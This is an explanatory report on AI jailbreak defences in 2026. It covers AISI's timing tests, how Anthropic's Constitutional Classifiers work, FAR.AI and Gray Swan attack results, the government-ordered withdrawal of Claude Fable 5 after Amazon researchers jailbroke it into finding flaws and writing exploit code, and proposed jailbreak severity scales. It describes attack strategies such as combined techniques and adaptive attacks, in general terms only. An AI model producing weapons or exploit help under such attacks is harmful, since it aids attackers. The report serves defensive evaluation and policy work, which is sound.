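The best-defended models of 2026 are much harder to jailbreak than their predecessors, at least for the kinds of misuse their developers guard against most closely. But attacks that take little effort still work on some rival models, and experts keep finding ways to jailbreak the best-defended ones.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The clearest sign of progress comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested two leading models released six months apart. Its team took 10 minutes to get past the older model's safeguards against biological misuse and over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to get past the newer model's. An attack that was already public worked on the older model, but the team had to invent a new one for the newer model. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

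Two tests are a small sample. Suppose again that a team is equally likely to find a jailbreak at any moment. If both models were equally hard to break, the newer one would last at least 42 times as long in only about one comparison in 43, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But on the same assumption, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 1,600, so "40 times" is only a rough estimate.

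The comparison also covers one of the most heavily defended subjects, and AISI chose which two models to show, so it doesn't show how other developers' models would do or how either model handles requests about fraud. But it does show that a developer can block the public attacks and make experts spend most of a day on an attack.

By late 2025, AISI had nevertheless broken every system it had tested, and the jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of similar models without safeguards.

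AISI found that models' capability was only weakly related to how well they resisted attacks. It compared their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a slight upward trend, far too weak to explain a fortyfold change. Davies, whose team at AISI carries out these attacks, credits companies' deliberate investment in defences.

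### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic made one such investment in Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters for its Claude models. The "constitution" is a plain-English list of what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

A language model without refusal training uses the list to write many harmful and harmless requests, along with answers. Developers translate and paraphrase these, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the two filters on the results. If a new danger appears, they can add a rule and generate new examples.

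One filter checks the user's message. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it. After each token it estimates

pₜ = P(the complete answer will be harmful | the first t tokens),

and the system stops the answer if pₜ rises above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype defence by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a jailbreak that made the prototype answer all ten in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a usable product.

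The team then built a more practical version to block help with chemical weapons. In an automated test, prepared jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the filters. The filters increased computation by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the filters, a difference that could be due to chance.

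Unlike prepared prompts, people can adapt their attacks to a defence. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a model into answering eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another borderline.

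The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it can respond to attacks as they appear. The 3,700 hours can't be compared with AISI's 7, because they include the time of hundreds of people with varied skills, nearly all of whom failed.

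Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal of its earlier test, because a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues reply that a complex weapons project needs many answers. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Someone with a 60% chance of getting each answer would have a 0.6% chance of getting ten in a row and about a 0.004% chance of getting twenty.

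That calculation assumes that the questions are equally hard and independent, and that the person can't find the missing answers elsewhere. In the test, the hardest question was answered in only four of the submitted reports and the easiest in more than 30. Willison's objection is strongest for harms that require only one or two answers.

### The 2026 successor

An answer can look harmless without the question that prompted it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore trained a filter that reads the two together. To reduce computing costs, they added a cheaper first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the main filter. In the final version, this check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already calculated while writing its answer. The probe works well with the main filter because it adds almost nothing to these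 costs and makes different mistakes.

The team paid testers to attack each version and counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it produced substantial detail on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost of the filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
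| One filter that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then larger filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then larger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version went through about 1,736 hours of attacks. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions.

The final version is clearly more efficient than the one with separate filters, but it is less certain that it is more secure. If it were no more secure, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two filters in sequence, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

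### Four developers and the same attacks

Anthropic was testing its own product. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* compared developers in July 2026 by running the same 1,500 attacks on four leading models. FAR.AI made 1,000 of the attacks by randomly combining 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. An experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500.

FAR.AI used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. It screened the attacks on small samples, then tried the successful ones on all 72 requests in a subject. It called an attack universal if the attack worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

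| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

FAR.AI reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", meaning that none of the 1,500 attacks met its standard for a universal jailbreak. The models may still have answered some harmful requests, since an attack that worked on half the requests in every subject would not have met that standard.

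The techniques can also be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the 1,000 random attacks were representative, the rule of three implies that up to 0.3% of all combinations, or about 300,000, might be universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which it considers particularly effective against the strongest models.

The judge was also strict. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of real successes (11% in cyber and 33% in biology) and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At the overall error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to score it at 75%. The judge may therefore have missed some jailbreaks, but probably not enough to explain the difference between none and hundreds.

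The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound for an attacker using FAR.AI's tools, not a market price. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

AISI's tests of OpenAI's models show why that warning matters. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reports that AISI developed one for cyber misuse in six hours. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's account, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with attacks prepared in advance, while AISI's experts could develop new ones for the model they were testing.

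### Scores at the end of 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The attacks include single messages and longer conversations, and the company keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. In November 2026 it published these results for three new models:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
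| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A low score does not establish whether a model has any universal jailbreaks. If every attempt on a given model had the same independent chance of success, an attacker seeking biological help would need about 24 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 11 against Gemini 4 Neon. In practice, some requests are much harder than others, and a company may ban the attacker before they succeed.

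Gray Swan also ran an open competition from 16 to 27 November in which people attacked 24 models without being told which was which. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% of the time, or 38 times as often, against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another comparison, the Safety Index, on 1 December. The index combines five tests, one of which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests that use common jailbreak techniques. It rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones, but gives more weight to the refusals. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and it is too new to show whether models have improved.

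Government testers have got past safeguards in ordinary chatbots. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused at first but later gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to estimate a success rate.

### The weakest model an attacker can use

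Davies reports that AISI took between about 30 minutes and 5 hours to jailbreak recent models from different developers. The time varied even more by subject, with one model taking about 5 hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies often build extra filters for a few dangerous subjects, so a model can have strong defences against biological misuse even when people post embarrassing jailbreaks of it on social media.

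A new version can also improve in one subject without improving in the rest. FAR.AI's expert-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

An attacker who doesn't care which model answers will use the suitable one that is cheapest to jailbreak. If Grok 4.5 is capable enough and costs $58 to jailbreak, raising the cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 from $14,000 to $100,000 will not stop that attacker. It may still stop someone who needs a capability that only Fable 5 has.

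FAR.AI argues that developers with weaker defences can catch up, because other companies already use a defence against every weakness it found. The layered safeguards on the best-defended models had taken more than a year of work.

Developers of open-weight models have a harder problem because users can remove the safeguards. AISI found that open-weight models took much less time to jailbreak than well-defended closed models, and about as long as less well-defended closed ones. According to a summary of Davies's talk, the difference between open and closed systems is about 15-fold.

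Artificial Analysis takes account of this by running open-weight models without safety filters, as an attacker could, but testing closed models through their developers' services. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models also did worst in Gray Swan's tests, but that finding was about how they behave as autonomous agents, not how well they resist jailbreaks.

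Developers can also repair a closed model after release, but they can't repair downloaded copies of an open-weight model. According to the security company F5, Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 and restored access in July 2026, having retrained a filter to block a reported technique in over 99% of cases. F5 notes that a jailbreak of an older model still worked.

### Attackers improve too

Davies thinks defenders are "a long way from cracking it", because AISI's team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defences have improved. He expects determined attackers to do the same.

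Other tests also suggest that the remaining weakness is to attacks that adapt. Franco (2026), at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 using 7,826 harmful requests. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports that disguises fixed in advance almost never worked, and that attacks that learned from the models' replies accounted for most of the successful ones. Zhu and colleagues report that, by 2026, well-funded attackers could also automate the search for a jailbreak that gets past deployed filters.

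If AISI's team was more skilled when it attacked the newer of its two models, the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours understates how much the defences improved. But the 7 hours also depended on the attackers' skill and tools at the time. Attackers using tools from a year later might break the same unchanged model much faster.

Some specialists have become more hopeful. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* notes that Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defending models against people trying to cause as much harm as possible. His organisation now describes security as "a choice, not a limit of technology". Its July results support this claim for attacks prepared in advance, which two developers had stopped and two had not. They support it much less for attacks that adapt, because FAR.AI didn't test any.

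### What a delay is worth

AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent misuse forever. The cost of building a model with a given capability has fallen quickly, so more people will be able to build or obtain one without safeguards. Strong defences on the leading models can delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

AISI calls the resulting gap an "adaptation buffer". It starts when defenders know about a capability, or can see it coming, and ends when malicious people can use it in practice. During this period, defenders can use the same capability for good, governments can strengthen their rules, and everyone can prepare.

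Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and hospitals need five months to repair them. Attackers will eventually get this ability, but if strong safeguards delay them for eight months, the hospitals finish the repairs three months before then. If the safeguards fail after two months, the hospitals are exposed for three months.

The length of the buffer depends on every model that has the capability. If defenders learn of it at time t₀, and attackers can first use model i for it at time tᵢ, then

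buffer = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) − t₀.

Better safeguards on one model increase only that model's tᵢ, so they lengthen the buffer only if attackers would otherwise have got the capability from that model first. Using outside data, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025. With that gap, even perfect safeguards on every closed model would provide a buffer of only about four to eight months, unless developers kept the capability out of open-weight models or defenders anticipated it before the first closed model had it.

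A few months may be enough to repair software but would not be enough to build a vaccine factory, so a buffer long enough to protect people from one danger may be far too short for another.

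## A government demand for a jailbreak-proof model, and the move to severity scores

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, because researchers had jailbroken it. Officials wanted the problem fixed before the model came back. Anthropic replied that probably no developer could build a jailbreak-proof model. Fable 5 returned 19 days later with a better filter but no guarantee against jailbreaks, and several companies began work on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

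### Withdrawn after three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using that ability.

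Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on Thursday night, 11 June, to share its report.

At 5:21 the next afternoon, Anthropic received an export-control order, a legal restriction on who may receive or use a technology. It barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

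At a technical meeting with officials the following Monday, Anthropic repeated that the government was exaggerating the danger, but did not persuade them. 张 (Zhang), in *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*, an article of 18 June in the Chinese financial press, reports that officials told journalists Anthropic must fix the flaw instead of arguing about its importance. They also wanted the company to keep testing all its most advanced models for jailbreaks and to report what it found. According to Zhang, the government wanted a model with no jailbreaks, but independent security experts increasingly doubted that this was possible.

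On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

### The case for the order

The National Security Agency (NSA) had concluded that people could bypass the safeguards that keep Fable 5's users from accessing Mythos's abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. If that is right, the modest results in Amazon's report are only a lower limit on the danger, because one team got them in a few days and an attacker with more time might get more. Officials who wait for evidence of a seriously harmful jailbreak may not get it until the harm has been done.

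The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says that the abilities Amazon reached were "dual-use", meaning both attackers and defenders can use them, and that the model was not supposed to provide them. A safeguard fails when it doesn't block what it was designed to block, however useful or harmful the output is.

Officials also had a practical reason for leaving the repair to Anthropic. According to Zhang, both the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) said they had too few people to track every possible jailbreak of every model on the market. The developer knows the system best and profits from selling it. The FDA likewise expects manufacturers to find and fix the flaws in their own medical devices.

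### The case against it

Anthropic objected to the order that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company described the jailbreak as narrow because it amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

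Further tests over the next two weeks supported the comparison with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

Anthropic's stated aim was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to catch the rest by monitoring, though it had never promised to stop every one. It keeps customers' data for 30 days for this monitoring. The company argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak set a standard that would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if regulators applied it to every company.

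The prediction is plausible, because AISI had broken every system it had tested by late 2025. But a government could apply a strict rule only to models with dangerous abilities that no other public model has, which would not affect most releases. The comparison with other models also comes from Anthropic itself. Anthropic called the jailbreak's output, including the exploit, routine defensive work, but its own list of restricted uses, published after the model's return, puts exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block.

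Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. corsummit (2026) reports that more than 300 people, among them Bruce Schneier and Alex Stamos, signed an open letter against the withdrawal. They argued that taking the best tools from defenders without a good reason was dangerous while their adversaries were advancing quickly. That is a real drawback of the order, and the government's case omits it. Whether the government's reason was good enough still depends on what the jailbreak could have led to.

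### A filter that blocks more than it needs to

Much of the dispute was about which outcomes count as failures. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous one is less likely to get through. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose the bookshop wants to protect the last chapter of each detective novel, where the detective names the murderer. To be safe, it tells the assistant not to discuss any of the last five chapters. A customer who tricks the assistant into describing the fifth chapter from the end has got past the safeguard, but still doesn't know who the murderer is.

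Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into the safety margin or a little beyond. A narrow harmful jailbreak, unlike a universal one, gets the model to do only one specific harmful thing. Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor.

A demand for no jailbreaks is a demand for complete elimination, where the set of failures, F, includes everything the safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic included only harmful outputs in F, and claimed only hardening against those. Neither side proposed a bounded guarantee.

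The officials could also have meant something narrower, that Anthropic should make this one technique stop working. That would be class elimination for a very small class, which a company can try to achieve in two weeks.

### What ended the dispute

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that recognises the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also wrongly refuses more requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

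When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws. A blocked user may therefore get much the same answer from this weaker model. If Anthropic is right that the technique never unlocked any special capability, this does no harm, but the new filter also made little difference to what attackers could do.

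Government researchers tested the safeguards as well. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed them before the controls came off, and Anthropic adds that CAISI found both the old and the new ones extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government:

- early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them before release
- quick warning of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
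- dedicated teams and computing power for joint research
- help in developing a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

These promises closely match the officials' demand for continued testing and reporting. The repair nearly meets the smaller demand too, but it did not eliminate the technique, which still works up to 1% of the time and which an attacker can adapt. Anthropic did not meet a demand for no jailbreaks. On the day the controls were lifted, it wrote that making any model fully resistant was probably impossible and that it expected people to find more jailbreaks of its own models. The government still let Fable 5 return, in practice accepting hardening along with a bigger role for itself in checking that work.

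Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. The next jailbreak could restart the dispute, because the two sides had not agreed in advance how severe a jailbreak must be before a model comes off the market.

### The scale for software flaws

Security teams already have a common system for rating the severity of software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). According to the security company Intigriti, a non-profit called FIRST owns CVSS, which scores flaws from 0 to 10 on factors such as how easy they are to exploit and how much damage that would do. Each score falls into one of five bands: none, low, medium, high or critical.

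Anthropic proposed a similar severity score for jailbreaks when it brought Fable 5 back, and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS. 0DIN, which pays researchers for reports of AI flaws, already used its own CVSS-like score to sort the hundreds of reports it receives each month. But a company's private score doesn't give developers and governments a shared way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

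### How the draft scale works

The draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyber-attacks, and its name is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. As Anthropic describes it, an assessor goes through these steps:

1. **Capability gain.** Decide how far one successful use takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Output that speeds up experts and could have severe consequences gets the top score of 4. Output that an expert must sort through to find the useful parts scores lower. If the gain is zero, stop here and record the jailbreak as CJS-0, "informational".
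2. **Breadth.** Decide how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single flaw scores zero.
3. **Ease of weaponisation.** Decide how much work and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack, for someone who already knows it. Less work means a higher score.
4. **Discoverability.** Decide how easily an attacker could learn the technique. It gets full marks if it is public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted person is keeping it secret.
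5. **Level.** Add the scores and convert the total into a provisional level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Assessors may raise this level, for example if no quick fix exists, but may never lower it.

If g, b, w and d are the scores on the four criteria, the total is

T = g + b + w + d if g > 0, and T = 0 if g = 0.

Two jailbreaks of the bookshop's assistant show how this works. For simplicity, suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 4 and the harm is learning an ending. One jailbreak reveals the endings of famous old novels. This jailbreak works on the first try for all of them and everyone knows about it, but the endings are in any encyclopedia.

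The other reveals the endings of forthcoming novels that publishers have sent to the shop in manuscript. It works on most of these novels but takes twenty carefully worded messages. Only one tester knows the method, and she has told only the shop.

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous old novels | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | 0 |
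| Forthcoming novels, method secret | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Forthcoming novels, method posted online | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| The same novels, after reviewers reveal the endings | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | 0 |

The last three rows describe the same assistant and the same method; only the circumstances differ. Anthropic gives the real example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, as SecurityBrief UK notes, because scanners and existing models can already find the flaw. Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10, the maximum, because it rates the flaw itself rather than what an attacker gains by learning of it.

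Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores fits that intention if each point, on any criterion, multiplies the risk by about the same amount. If each point doubles it, going from 8 to 12 in the table makes the jailbreak 16 times as serious. Moving from one honest tester to everybody on the internet could easily increase the risk by more than that. Nobody has measured how much each point multiplies the risk, so the total ranks jailbreaks but doesn't estimate their harm.

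### The November version

In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by how much capability an attacker gains, how wide their scope is and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely match the first three in Anthropic's draft.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A shared scale would let them compare findings, which was the main purpose of the exercise. But SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, is not a member.

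### Developers who grade themselves

A company that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an incentive to score them low. The rule that nobody may lower a provisional level gives some protection, but the company can still be lenient at the earlier steps, which all require judgement. A zero for capability gain ends the process.

Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release and knows people at others. Even so, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which he co-wrote, companies dispute the severity of outsiders' findings, decide alone how long a repair will take and don't guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. A common severity scale helps researchers argue their case, but they still need someone other than the company to settle the dispute.

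The Amazon jailbreak led to Fable 5's removal from the market and prompted Anthropic to begin drafting the scale. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, so its capability gain was zero and it rates CJS-0, or "informational." That rating is defensible, because an attacker gains nothing from a second source of the same help. But officials who think a small breach is a sign of a larger one to come would want a score for that possibility. Assessors may raise a level when they think the scoring underestimates the risk, and an independent assessor might be more willing to do so.

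Measuring a jailbreak against other tools creates another difficulty. Suppose two companies' models have the same dangerous ability, and people jailbreak both. Each company could point to the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool and score its own jailbreak at zero, although the ability would be unavailable if both companies had good safeguards. Assessors can avoid this by counting only what other models will do without a jailbreak, as Anthropic did in its statement of 12 June. That doesn't help if a rival releases the ability openly, because the score then falls even though the danger to the public has risen.

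Discoverability is hard to judge for a different reason. A tester who keeps a jailbreak secret can't know whether somebody else has found it too, because attackers have no reason to announce what they find. Herr and colleagues found that about one in eight software flaws had more than one discoverer.

### A floor for the whole model

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards avoids some of these problems by judging a model's defences as a whole. The *AI Security Leaderboard* defines a set of popular jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack of this kind can reliably get it to give practical help with cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

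The standard specifies the attacks a model must withstand and leaves the exact defences to its developer. FAR.AI chose attacks that other companies' working products already resist, so a developer can't claim the task is impossible. FAR.AI recommends several layers of defence, including separate filters for questions and answers and monitors for the model's reasoning and internal activity, so that one layer can catch what another misses. It compares this approach to an aircraft that can land after an engine fails.

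| | CVSS | Anthropic's draft scale | FAR.AI's Minimal Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people assess | One software flaw | One jailbreak | A model's safeguards as a whole |
| Result | A score from 0 to 10 | A level from 0 to 4 | The model meets it or does not |
| If a rival's model offers the same help freely | No change to the base score | The level can fall to 0 | No change |
| If rivals' defences improve | No change to the base score | The level can rise if their models stop offering the same help | FAR.AI can raise the requirement |

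The two approaches to jailbreaks can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A model that can be jailbroken with well-known attacks fails FAR.AI's standard, even if each of those jailbreaks is CJS-0 because the same help is available elsewhere. A model can also meet the standard and still have a CJS-4 jailbreak that an expert discovers later. Version 1.0 of the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

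Meeting the standard shows only that a developer has caught up with the better-defended products, and even those may not be safe enough. FAR.AI suggests that governments could use the standard to decide what to buy and where to spend limited testing budgets (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). If governments had done so in June, the standard would have directed their attention to models that anyone could jailbreak cheaply, and probably not to Fable 5.

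### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A severity level still isn't enough to decide whether to keep a model on the market. Someone has to decide, for example, that a CJS-3 jailbreak still unrepaired after a week is unacceptable, and that choice depends on how much people value the model's benefits as well as how much they fear an attack.

Developers know their models best, but they are biased toward keeping them on sale, because they earn the revenue and bear only part of the harm if a model helps an attacker. Officials have the opposite bias. People will blame them for an attack they could have prevented, but hardly anyone will blame them for software flaws that defenders missed because a model was unavailable.

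Companies are nevertheless moving towards setting more of the rules themselves. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Such a body could agree on definitions quickly and draw on people who understand the models, but it would also let the companies that sell the models decide how much risk everyone else must accept.

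*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving that decision to the government. Federal agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Independent examiners inside the companies would check that the safeguards were in place. This is similar to how the nuclear regulator uses a design-basis threat and mock attacks.

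Anthropic, too, wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. It complained that the June order came without technical details and outside any process set by law. Rules written before a release would address much of that complaint and give a company less room to redefine a failure after someone has found one. They would also require the government to employ enough people to check the companies' evidence, and the NSA and CAISI said in June that they did not have enough.
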